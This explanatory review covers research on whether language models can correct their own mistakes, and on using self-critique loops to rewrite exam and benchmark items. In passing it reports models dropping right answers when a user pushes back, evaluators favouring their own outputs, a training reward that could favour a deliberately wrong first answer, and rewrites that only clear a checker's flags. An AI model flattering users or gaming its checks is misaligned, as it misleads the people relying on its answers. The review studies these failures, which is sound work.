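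The 98.4% probably overstates how much these models could have repaired on their own. The researchers wrote most of the checklists with the help of reference answers, so telling a model which point it failed may also reveal part of the solution. The contrast is still large, which is encouraging for faults that people can list in advance, such as those in a rubric of item-writing flaws.

### Where a second look pays

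Some models did improve on their own. Lee and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 could correct its answers on AIME-24, a set of competition mathematics problems, though it gained only 0.8 points on RefineBench. On RefineBench's law problems, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. GPT-5, by contrast, did better in mathematics and statistics than in law. Law makes up about 140 of the 1,000 problems, so the largest of these gains equals about 11 answers.

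Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, looked for tasks that suit self-correction. One was satisfiability, in which the model must assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula is true. A correct assignment can be very hard to find, but checking one only requires substituting the values. Self-correction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% without making any correct answer wrong, and raised Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%.

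Self-correction was much less consistent on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, but it answered only 2.5% of the questions correctly both times. It changed more than three quarters of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected a larger number of wrong answers, as one would expect if most of its right answers were guesses.

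On another reasoning benchmark, the gains tended to be larger in the parts where two language models rated answers as easier to verify. Stav and colleagues did not compare self-correction with repeated sampling, so some of the gains may come from the extra attempt. The extra attempt seems less likely to explain the satisfiability results, where the models kept nearly all their right answers.

These results and Zhang's counts show that self-correction sometimes works. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of Zhang's 28 trials on yes/no reading questions, but in only 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal inference. A developer would have to measure the effect of self-correction on the particular model, task and prompt.

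### "Are you sure?"

A request to check an answer can also suggest that the answer is wrong. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues tested this with their FlipFlop experiment. Ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks, and a simulated user then challenged every answer, right or wrong. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 points.

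When challenged, GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones. But 88% of its answers had been right, so the challenges still lowered its accuracy by 6.4 points. The size of the drop also depended on the challenge's tone. Across the ten models, "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8 points, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 23.

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, repeated the idea with newer models on 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. The table gives the number of right answers:

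| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |

When asked whether it was sure, Gemini 3 Pro corrected seven wrong answers and made two right answers wrong. GPT-5.2 corrected six and made 72 right answers wrong. It did better when told that it was wrong, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse. A critique prompt that works for one model may therefore fail for another, and even a small change in its wording may do harm. Zhang compared five revision instructions on 11 models and found that more forceful requests to switch answers increased new errors more than corrections.

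What a model does after its answer is challenged seems to strongly affect whether its next answer is right. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave six models arithmetic puzzles that required following two counters through several rounds. They compared each challenged conversation with an identical one without the challenge. Without a challenge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in 15% of its second answers. Under four of the six polite challenges, it did so in 70% to 91%, and between 85% and 94% of those recalculated answers were right.

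Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched answers without recalculating. When a user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, it switched in 98% of the replies that contained no working, and it was more likely to abandon right answers than wrong ones. The two models might look similar in a count of changed answers, but only Sonnet 4.6 was correcting itself. This favours asking a model to solve a suspect exam question again over asking whether it still agrees with the answer key.

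### Models that check while they think

Reasoning models already do some self-refinement before they answer, so the first draft a user sees may be the model's second or third attempt.

In theory, such checking can help even when it is poor. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves, for a simplified kind of problem, that checking improves accuracy as long as its error rates stay within certain bounds. For example, suppose a model gets a step right 80% of the time, and its check passes 90% of right attempts and 50% of wrong ones. If the model repeats the step until an attempt passes, the result is right 88% of the time (0.72/(0.72 + 0.10)). Rejecting a right attempt by mistake does little harm, because the next attempt is usually right too.

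Self-refinement works for slips, where another attempt has a good chance of going better, but it does little for errors the model makes every time, such as a false claim it learned in training.

Models don't always check their work most where checking would be most useful. *First Try Matters* (2025) located the first candidate answer in models' written reasoning and measured how much text followed it. The models did more checking after that answer on easier problems than on harder ones.

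This ability has not made later rounds of refinement much more productive either. Lee and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro think for longer, which improved its answers but not its gains from one turn to the next. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, wrote 70% less reasoning after the first turn. On one probability problem, it explored several approaches at first, but by the third turn it was mainly confirming that its existing solution looked consistent.

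Reasoning models weaken the 2023 conclusion that models usually make their answers worse when they review them. On RefineBench, the commercial reasoning models lost at most 0.8 points, far less than GPT-4 lost on school mathematics. But reasoning models have not overturned the finding that models repair errors much better once someone else has found them. RefineBench covers models from 2025, and stronger models should find more of their own errors. They also make fewer errors in their first answers, which leaves them fewer corrections to offset any right answers they change to wrong ones.

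## Where the feedback comes from

Models repair errors far better than they find them, so an obvious remedy is to get the critique from another source. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, also attribute failures of self-correction to the critique rather than the rewrite. Sources of critique differ mainly in whether they give the model information it lacked when it wrote the draft.

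| Source of the critique | What it can add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | A second look | The reasoning behind the draft is still in the prompt |
| Same model, fresh conversation | A second look without that reasoning | Same gaps in knowledge |
| Another model | Possibly different knowledge | Models share many errors |
| Retrieved document | Facts | The search may find the wrong page |
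| Program or proof checker | The result of a test | Someone has to state the problem in a form it can test |
| Person | Knowledge, and what the user wanted | Slow and expensive |

Tayal and colleagues also count notes saved from earlier attempts and searches through several candidate solutions, but the critiques in both still have to come from one of the sources in the table.

### A fresh conversation or a second model

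The simplest change is to start a new conversation, so that the model sees the draft without the exchange that produced it. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, planted five errors in each, and had the same model review them.

| Review by the same model | Planted errors found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% |
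| Original conversation, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Fresh conversation, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| Fresh conversation, draft only | 27.1% | 31.5% |

Showing the model only the draft in a new conversation led to fewer false alarms than a first review in the original conversation, but it did not find more errors, and the overall difference was not significant. Song left out one run because its records could not be trusted; including it would have made the difference significant. A second review in the same conversation was clearly worse than a review in a new one. Starting a new conversation takes almost no effort, so it is probably worth doing, but the gain is small at best.

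All four kinds of review caught between 40% and 50% of the planted factual errors. These rates may overstate how well Claude would catch its own factual errors. It may well have learned the correct version of a fact that someone else changed, but not of one it got wrong through ignorance.

In a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) added reviewers from other developers. One fresh review by Claude and one by another model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the outside models. GPT-5.4 may be a better reviewer regardless of which model wrote the draft. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude.

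Different models also miss many of the same things. Song cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who analyzed more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a four-option question, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, which weakens the case for having one leading model check another's exam questions.

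Feedback from a second model can help a weak one. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the small model Mistral-7B gave fewer stereotyped or toxic answers on all 12 tests with comments from a DeepSeek model than with a general instruction to avoid such answers. But on four of the tests, Mistral-7B did better with the general instruction and step-by-step reasoning than with DeepSeek's comments.

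### Why a model is a poor judge of its own work

As the invented birthdays suggest, self-criticism cannot supply a fact that the model never learned.

Models may also be biased towards their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) collected GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and human summaries of 2,000 news articles. Each model then compared pairs of summaries, one of them its own, and had to say either which was its own or which was better. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

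All three models tended to favour their own summaries. Some of this preference could be deserved, since GPT-4 probably writes better summaries than Llama 2. But when two models each rate their own summary above the other's, at least one of them must be wrong.

To test whether recognition causes the preference, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Both passed 90% accuracy after training on 500 articles, and the better a model recognised its summaries, the more it favoured them. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reversed their preference when the researchers swapped the labels showing each summary's source. These results are good evidence that recognition causes the preference, but not proof.

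The bias may matter less inside a refinement loop, where the critic usually sees one draft at a time. When models were shown one summary at a time, only GPT-4 could recognise its own much better than chance. Even GPT-4 could not do this with every kind of text. Panickssery and colleagues cite an earlier test on short fables in which it was right less than half the time.

Xu and colleagues, whose Yoruba translations showed GPT-4 overrating its revisions, measured how such a bias grows. They define self-bias as the average gap between a model's score for its own output and the true score:

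bias = (1/n) × Σ (own score − true score)

Gemini's bias rose from 9.6 to 17.6 over ten rounds of refinement, and GPT-3.5's rose from 19.6 to 21.9, on a scale where the largest possible bias is 25. A single graduate student supplied the true scores for these translations, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the bias also grew on 100 mathematics problems with known answers, and on a task where a program checked whether the text contained every required word.

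Even without favouritism, a model may not be able to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had 14 models write several answers to each question and then choose the best. In 54 of 56 comparisons, the chosen answers were not significantly better than answers picked at random from the same sets.

GPT-4-turbo improved from 93.6% to 94.3% on school mathematics and from 79.9% to 80.1% on trivia. The smallest Llama 2 model fell from 37.1% to 20.2% on trivia, far worse than picking at random. The measured benefits were tiny, although a non-significant result does not prove there is no benefit. Stronger models tended to choose better, so this 2024 result may understate what current models can do.

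Jiang and colleagues then made the choice easier by replacing the wrong trivia answers with correct answers to other questions, and by multiplying or dividing the wrong mathematics answers by 100. The models now chose much better. They could reject absurd answers but not their own plausible mistakes. A self-check on exam questions would probably have the same weakness, catching gibberish but missing plausible invented terms such as "the lesser aorta".

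### Looking things up and running the code

A search engine can supply a fact that the model lacks. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, built a refinement loop around one:

1. The model answers a question, reasoning step by step.
2. It reads a prompt asking what is wrong with the answer, and writes a search query.
3. A program sends the query to Google and adds up to 400 characters from the top result to the prompt. The model can use the search tool up to seven times.
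4. Using the results, the model writes a critique of whether the answer is plausible and true, followed by a corrected answer.
5. The loop runs for up to three rounds, but stops early if two corrections in a row leave the answer unchanged.

ChatGPT was tested on 500 questions from each of three sets. The scores below are averaged across the sets, with partial credit for words shared with a reference answer.

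| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| First answer | 62.1 |
| Same loop, but the model makes up the evidence | 64.4 |
| Vote among ten answers | 64.6 |
| Loop with search | 69.8 |
| Loop with search, applied only to wrong answers | 74.5 |

Search accounted for most of the gain. With an older model, text-davinci-003, it accounted for all of the gain, since the loop added 5.6 points with search and nothing without it. The last row shows that the loop still damaged good answers even with search. ChatGPT would have gained almost five more points if it had been told which answers to leave alone.

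Gou and colleagues also used a commercial toxicity detector as the critic. The share of prompts that led ChatGPT to write something toxic at least once in 25 tries fell from 19.2% to 4.0%. But the same detector judged the final text, so ChatGPT was revising its output with feedback from the tool used to evaluate it.

For code, the outside information can come from running the program. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) had models write code, run it, explain in words what it does, and compare the explanation with the task.

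In one of their examples, the task is to find customers who have both an order "On Road" and an order "Shipped". The first database query finds customers with either kind, and the explanation of the query shows that it doesn't match the task. The second searches for a single order with both statuses. No order can have two statuses at once, so the query returns an empty table, which makes the mistake easy to notice. The third finds the two groups of customers separately and keeps the names that appear in both.

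On 500 short Python problems, GPT-4's success rate rose from 72.8% to 80.6% when its feedback included the result of running one test per problem. Two more tests per problem were hidden from the model and used for grading. The best version of the loop that ran no code reached 76.4%, so execution contributed about half of the gain. In a code-translation task, GPT-4 improved from 77.3% to 90.4%, but the same tests determined both which programs to revise and which were correct, so a working program was never revised and could not get worse.

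Most new programs come without tests. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) describes loops in which the model writes both the program and its tests. Running the program shows accurately what it does, but the expected answer is only as reliable as the model that wrote it. An exam question has much the same problem when one model writes both the question and its answer key.

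A small amount of trustworthy information can help a lot. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 sums in base 9, a number system without the digit 9. It solved 46.4% of them after seeing correct worked examples, but 13.1% when the examples contained false steps. Self-correction raised the lower figure to only 14.8%.

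The researchers then gave the model one example they knew was clean, so it could compare the others with that example. Across all their tasks, this method improved accuracy by an average of 17.8%, although it also included voting among several answers.

People can tell a model what they wanted, which no reference work contains. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions made with and without a user's comment on the first response. In naturally occurring cases, a large model resolved the user's problem 70% of the time without the comment and 89% with it. A small model's rate rose from 26% to 53%. A teacher's comment that the class never studied the heart would help in the same way.

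### Training a model to correct itself

Developers can also train a model to revise better, so that it needs less help later, but the model can learn to leave its answers alone instead. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) observed this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition mathematics problems in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The last two columns give shares of all problems.

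| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left unchanged | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe, their method | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The model in the third row had learned never to correct anything. Training a model to copy old corrections also prepared it poorly for new mistakes, because the training changed the kinds of mistakes it made.

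SCoRe uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. A model rewarded only for right answers can earn the full reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it, so this reward alone is not enough to teach self-correction.

SCoRe therefore has two stages. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the untrained model. Many first answers are still wrong, so the model has to learn to fix them. In the second stage, both answers earn a reward, with a bonus for improvement:

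bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. If α is 2, the total reward is 1 + 2 = 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 2 for giving two right answers, and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. Because a correction earns more than two right answers, a model might learn to give a wrong answer first. There is little sign of that here, as accuracy on the first answer rose by 7.4 points.

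Kumar and colleagues report a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, but most of that comes from revision no longer lowering the score. The untrained model lost 11.2 points when it revised its answers, and the trained model gained 4.4. The trained model corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from about 10%, while the share of right answers it changed to wrong ones fell from 30% to about 2%. On a set of programming problems, revision added 3.0 points before training and 12.2 after.

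The trained model also did better than voting, unlike the prompted loops in the previous section. With 32 solutions per problem, voting alone added 7.4 points. Using half of the 32 for first attempts and half for correcting them, then voting, added 10.5 points.

Another option is to train a separate critic. Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) did this for a system that predicts whether a user will like a book or film. One small model describes the user's tastes, another criticises the description, and the first revises it until the critic approves.

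A language model produced the training data by criticising descriptions that had led to wrong predictions. A critique was kept only if the revised prediction matched what the user actually liked. This filter is weak because the prediction is yes or no, so any critique that makes the model switch from a wrong prediction will pass, however poor its reasoning. The full system raised revenue on an advertising platform by 2.2%, but this does not show how much the critic contributed.

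Training on critiques can work even when the model writes them itself. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method that gives one copy of a model feedback on an answer and trains a second copy to answer as the first would. In some settings, self-written feedback matched the best gains from ordinary training on examples. But the model writing the feedback could sometimes see a reference answer, so the feedback was not always purely its own.

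### When a critique helps most

A critique seems to help most when it includes a fact or test result that the model did not have when it wrote the draft, although some critiques help without new information and some that include it help little.

New information does not always help. On one set of simple word problems, Gou and colleagues found that text-davinci-003's score fell from 84.0% to 80.7% even though it could run its programs. Running a program shows its output, but not whether the program answers the question. Tayal and colleagues add that a model may receive an accurate error report and still misidentify the cause.

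An outside critic is also little help if it rejects a fact the task depends on. In preliminary runs for *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, GPT-5 mini gave feedback on sums whose reference answers used base 9. It did not reliably accept that convention, and the model it was helping to train gained little accuracy.

A model can sometimes improve a draft without new information, especially when checking an answer is much easier than writing one, as in the logic problems that Stav and colleagues studied. SCoRe's model also improved its drafts without new information, although its training had relied on known answers.

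For test items, the most useful additions would probably be a textbook passage for checking the answer key and a syllabus for checking whether the question belongs in the course.

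## Rewriting test items after self-critique

Language models write many invalid test items. *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (2024) describes an experiment in which 11 models wrote short questions about everyday situations, each with two options. An item counted as valid only if one rater accepted it and two other people then both picked the option that the model had marked as more plausible. Only 10% of BLOOM-7B's items passed, compared with about 46% of those by Llama 2 70B, the best of the group. Both models are old, and current ones should do much better. But test developers still have to decide whether to discard bad drafts or try to fix them, and self-refinement looks like an easy way to fix them.

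### Who has proposed it

Rewriting test items after self-critique seems to have no single inventor. In *MCQG-SRefine*, Yao, Parashar and colleagues (2024) say they were the first to use self-refinement for questions in the style of the USMLE, the US licensing exam for doctors, and they had experts judge the results. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* also uses a loop, which it likens to Self-Refine, to write questions that were then given to students as exams.

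*Development of a Universal Prompt as a Scalable Generative AI-Assisted Tool* contains a prompt that teachers can paste into any chatbot to have it criticise and revise a medical question. Teachers then have to check the results themselves. *Prompt engineering for single-best-answer multiple-choice questions in licensing examinations* recommends a longer workflow, in which the model criticises an item, rewrites only the parts that failed and checks the new version against the full list of requirements before an expert edits it. Its evidence that refinement helps comes from earlier studies.

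*Artificial Intelligence Meets Item Analysis (AI meets IA)* describes a test of a prompt that tells ChatGPT to find and explain the flaws in a question and return a corrected version. According to Moore and Diana, the test used 13 examples from the NBME, one for each kind of flaw. The test lacked a normal mix of good items, so it could not show how often the prompt would lead ChatGPT to "correct" a question with no flaws.

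Laverghetta, Luchini and colleagues (2024) built a different kind of loop in *The creative psychometric item generator*, but suggested that future versions could use separate language models to rate each item and explain how to improve it.

Deroy and Maity (2025) tested a loop of repeated criticism in *STRIVE*, but the loop revises a question's rating and leaves the question unchanged. Two modules take turns listing the question's strengths and flaws until they give the same scores twice in a row. On one set of school questions, this raised the correlation between GPT-4's relevance scores and those of human experts from 0.26 to 0.42.

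### A loop for medical exam questions

The loop that Yao and colleagues built is the most detailed of these proposals. All of its steps use GPT-4:

1. The model receives a summary of a real patient's case, averaging about 419 words. It also receives a topic from a list of 41, such as choosing the most likely diagnosis, and a test point, which is the medical concept behind the correct answer. Either experts or GPT-4 chose the topic and test point.
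2. It writes a patient description, a question, a key and distractors, in that order. A search program supplies similar questions from an existing question bank as examples.
3. It answers its own question, with the options shuffled, and explains its reasoning.
4. It scores and comments on the description, question, key, distractors and reasoning, using 30 criteria. These include whether the description gives away the answer and whether the distractors reflect common mistakes.
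5. It rewrites the question using the critique, then answers and criticises the new version.
6. The loop stops when the total score passes 90% of the maximum, or after four rounds.

About 80% of the questions went through all four rounds. It is unclear why so few stopped sooner, since the average score was already about 90% in the first round.

The patient's case provides facts that the model would otherwise have to recall or make up, but the model must still determine which answer is correct and whether any distractor is also defensible.

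In an example about sepsis, GPT-4's ordinary question contained irrelevant details, listed the options in inconsistent formats and gave away the answer in the patient description. The self-critique loop fixed all three problems, most of which were visible in the text.

### What the experts preferred

Two medical students with at least two years of hospital experience compared the loop's questions with questions GPT-4 had written from the same cases without the loop. The students did not know which were which. A licensed physician then discussed the pairs with them and made the final decision.

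In the final verdict, the loop won 72.5% of pairs, plain GPT-4 won 17.5%, and 10% were ties. These percentages would fit a sample of 40 pairs, with 29 wins, 7 losses and 4 ties for the loop. That margin is too large to attribute to chance, but Yao and colleagues compared the loop with a single draft, so some of its advantage may come from the extra attempts.

The most obvious change was in length. When experts chose the topics, the average question shrank from 203 words in the first round to 84 in the fourth, and the experts thought the shorter questions read more like the real exam. GPT-4 had copied long passages from the cases, apparently because it was instructed not to invent facts. Yao and colleagues report that changing the prompt did not fix the copying, so the critique probably helped shorten the questions.

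The experts also rated the new questions as harder. These are the final ratings for questions on expert-chosen topics:

| Version | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| After the loop | 15% | 45% | 40% |

When GPT-4 chose the topics, the share of easy questions fell less, from 75% to 50%. The rise in hard questions is uncertain, because one of the two medical students rated only 5% as hard both before and after the loop, and no students took the questions. Some of the added difficulty was undesirable, because in 7.5% of cases the loop cut so much information that the correct answer became harder to work out. Such a question may separate strong students from weak ones less well than the easy version did.

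GPT-4's own scores barely reflected the improvement that the experts saw. On expert-chosen topics, the average score was 90.3% in the first round and 90.1% in the fourth. The first round had the best score for 30% of questions, and the rest were split about evenly among the other three rounds. If the scores had varied at random, each round would have had the best score for 25% of questions.

One reason may be that the criteria matched expert opinion poorly. When Yao and colleagues used all 30 criteria to predict which version the experts had preferred, the scores agreed with the final verdict in 67.5% of pairs, with a kappa of only 0.226. They then tried every combination of the 11 most predictive criteria, and the best combination, which had 10, raised agreement to 80% and kappa to 0.539.

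On 40 pairs, that is 32 correct predictions instead of 27. Eleven criteria can form 2,047 combinations, and the researchers chose the one that best fitted verdicts they already had, so it would probably do worse on new questions. They also chose it after the loop had used all 30 criteria to decide what to revise, so it didn't affect the revisions.

GPT-4 also compared the two versions across the full set of questions and preferred the loop's version about 80% of the time. This adds little to the human result, because in a separate check of such comparisons, GPT-4 gave inconsistent verdicts on 35% of pairs when the order of the questions changed.

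### Did the loop remove invalid items?

The experiment did not really measure this. Yao and colleagues do not report how many questions had a wrong key, two correct answers or no correct answer. These counts cannot be inferred from the experts' preferences, because an expert may prefer the better written of two invalid questions.

The closest measure is the share of questions with factual errors, which was 7.5% for plain GPT-4 and 5% for the loop, or three questions versus two in a sample of 40.

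On expert-chosen topics, GPT-4's answers to its own questions matched its keys no more often after revision. It picked the key for 89.8% of first drafts and for 86% of the questions that reached the fourth round. When it missed the key, the key may have been wrong or the question may have been hard.

QUEST-AI, a system that generates, verifies and refines USMLE-style questions, had a more direct test. Bedi and colleagues published the results in 2025, and *Toward Automated Evaluation of AI-Generated Item Drafts in Clinical Assessment* (Afrin, Ha and colleagues, 2025) summarises them. Three physicians and two medical students tried to tell the system's questions from human-written ones and were right 51.8% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The reviewers unanimously accepted 64% of the AI-written questions and flagged the rest for problems such as several correct answers or a wrong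 key.

The summary does not give separate figures for drafts and refined questions, so it is unclear how many questions refinement fixed. But it does show that sounding like a real exam question is a poor guide to validity. A loop that mainly improves style could make every question sound realistic and still leave a third of them unusable.

### Better examples instead of critiques

Some loops improve items without criticising or repairing any of them. Laverghetta and colleagues built one for creativity tests in which a person reads about a dilemma and proposes a solution. These items have no answer key, but a bad one might leave the problem unclear or lead everyone to the same solution.

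A model first writes scenarios from lists of names, places and activities. A program removes any that are too short or hard to read, or that contain phrases such as "on the one hand", which often signal a choice between two ready-made solutions. Language models then answer each remaining scenario 10 to 20 times. In many trials, they play people with different backgrounds or personalities. A small trained model scores the answers for originality. Four scenarios that drew original answers become the examples in the next prompt, and the process runs for five rounds.

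In one early scenario, a gardener called Noah has a customer who keeps asking for extra work, and the problem is unclear. In the fifth round, the same word list led to a story in which a new family steals plants from a community garden and sells them, and the teacher who might help is a friend of the thieves.

The models' answers became more original over the five rounds, with originality scores more than doubling in some cases. But the loop had selected scenarios that produced original answers, and the scoring model's ratings correlated only 0.41 with human ratings. Better evidence comes from human raters who did not know which round an item came from. They judged that many more of the later items had the right amount of complexity, while difficulty changed little. Laverghetta and colleagues warn against using the items before people have tried them.

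Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *Generating Better Items for Cognitive Assessments Using Large Language Models*, used GPT-3 to write items that test whether one sentence follows from another. They used human answers to find the three existing items with the best discrimination and the three with the worst, showed GPT-3 both sets, and asked for new items like the best.

Only 92 of the 400 new items passed review by four doctoral students. Of these, 60 went into a trial with human participants, and in three of the four categories they discriminated better than the human-written originals. The trial had usable data from only 18 people, so this is weak evidence. The trial also did not include the 308 items that the reviewers rejected or the program removed.

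### Repairs that experts judged

Moore and Diana review several experiments with rewritten items. The most revealing is a small pilot by Firoozi and colleagues (2025) that combined checks for six item-writing rules, rewriting by GPT-4o, and a check of the answer key. Experts then reviewed 20 macroeconomics items and found that 17 had no flaws and 18 had acceptable language, but only 14 still tested the intended content. At least three of the items without writing flaws therefore no longer tested that content, and a reviewer looking only for such flaws would have approved them.

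Evaluators can disagree about whether a rewrite improves a test item. Iembo and colleagues (2026) used 38 criteria to compare 36 health-sciences questions with their revised versions. Ten outside evaluators found no significant overall difference, but four of the study's authors, who had calibrated their ratings together, favoured the revisions. The calibration may have made them better at noticing improvements, or they may have been more inclined to see them.

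Düsterbeck and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the rewriting process by using a separate AI agent for each quality criterion and training a program to choose the sequence of agents, with a language model's quality score as the reward. Six experts compared this system with a fixed sequence on 30 German biochemistry questions. They preferred the trained system's stems but saw no advantage in its answer options. Both methods rewrote questions that the researchers had deliberately made faulty using a model, so the comparison does not show how much either would help with ordinary drafts.

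Involving a person may not be enough either. Menze and colleagues (2026) studied 19 teachers who wrote 152 items, some with AI support. The AI-supported items had more flags for writing flaws, and the teachers interacted less with them. Menze and colleagues attribute this in their title to automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine produces. Moore and Diana are more cautious because the tasks came in a fixed order, teachers chose whether to edit, and the automatic flags were imperfect.

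### Fixing one flaw and adding another

Researchers also use multiple-choice tests to measure AI models, and these tests, called benchmarks, have many of the same defects as school exams. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, built a toolkit that checks benchmark items for three problems:

- *Contamination* means that the item appears online, where a model may have seen it in training.
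- A *shortcut* is a clue in the options that lets a model pick the key without knowing the question.
- *Writing errors* are violations of a rubric of 19 rules.

The shortcut check has to distinguish answers based on superficial clues from answers based on good reasoning. Suppose a model sees only the options, which are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. It might choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. Or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling, which is close to answering the real question. The toolkit therefore has models guess the question as well, and reports a shortcut only when the answer is right and the guess is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, this reduced the apparent share of items with shortcuts from 83% to 6%.

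Balepur and colleagues used the toolkit on 12 benchmarks and found writing errors in all of them. In seven, more than 90% of items seemed to break at least two rules. Every item in HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday situations that a model helped to write, broke at least two. Benchmarks taken from exams that educators wrote had far fewer errors.

These errors could affect which model looks best. Ten models averaged 75% on items with two or more writing errors and 83% on the rest. The errors may not explain the whole gap, since the flawed items may also have been harder for other reasons. When the researchers removed the flawed items, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third place to first. Removing the same number of items at random changed the ranking less.

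Earlier attempts to improve benchmarks had mixed results. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of a popular benchmark, with extra distractors written by language models. According to the toolkit, the share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. One item asks how an element's atomic number changes, and the correct answer is "zero", but a model added the distractor "does not change", which means the same thing. Scores fell, as the designers wanted, but partly because some questions had become unfair.

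Balepur and colleagues then had three models rewrite TruthfulQA items. The models did not have to find any flaws, because the prompt listed the ones that the toolkit had detected. The toolkit then checked the new versions:

| Model | Two or more flaws before | Two or more flaws after | No flaws after | Gained a new flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 64% | 26% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet | 97% | 64% | 32% | 68% |
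| Qwen 235B | 97% | 68% | 26% | 62% |

This is a poor result, given that a model usually repairs errors much better once something else has found them. One explanation is that revising an item to satisfy one rule can break another. For example, a model that lengthens a distractor to make it plausible may also introduce an ambiguous word or a grammatical mismatch with the stem.

Another explanation is that some of the flaws are not real. No expert confirmed them, and the toolkit's best single judge of writing errors agreed only moderately with human labels. If each of the 19 rule checks wrongly flagged just 5% of sound items, independently of the others, then 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%, of sound items would have at least one flag. The true rate of new flaws could therefore be well below the reported one. Some of the original flaws may also have been impossible to fix because they were false alarms.

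### How a rewrite can hide a defect

Suppose the heart item asks which chamber pumps blood into "an artery", which makes both ventricles correct. A model could fix this by changing the stem to "the pulmonary artery" and the key to the right ventricle. The new item is sound, but it no longer tests whether students know how blood leaves the heart for the rest of the body. If the teacher's plan still lists the item under that topic, the test has a gap that nobody can see by reading the item alone.

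The loop can also make a false premise more convincing. If the critique flags "the lesser aorta" as unclear, the model might add that this vessel supplies the upper body. A reviewer who would have questioned the strange term may now accept it.

Afrin and colleagues found a case in which a model suggested only a wording change to an item with a more serious problem. GPT-4 had drafted a question whose patient description hinted at acute kidney injury, but whose key was about protein and blood in the urine. A physician objected that those signs may not appear in that condition, and that the draft lacked focus. When GPT-4 reviewed the draft, it called the question clear and relevant, and suggested only rewording the key to match the format of the other options.

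After a loop like this, the critic's approval is also weaker evidence that an item is valid. The model has rewritten each item until the critic finds no more faults, so most of the remaining faults are ones it cannot detect by running the same check again.

### Revising or discarding

Of the hundred typical items from Maeda and Lu's state tests, 34 are bad, and their classifier flagged 35 items, including 22 of the bad ones. Discarding the flagged items leaves 65, of which 12, or 18%, are bad. Rewriting them instead keeps all 100, but the rewrites have to repair at least 16 of the 22 flagged bad items to match that 18%, even if they spoil no good ones. If the rewrites only remove whatever triggered the flags, all 100 items will pass the next check and 34 will still be bad.

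Successful rewriting would leave 82 good items instead of 53. But when new drafts take almost no effort to produce, the reviewers' time matters more than the number of items kept.

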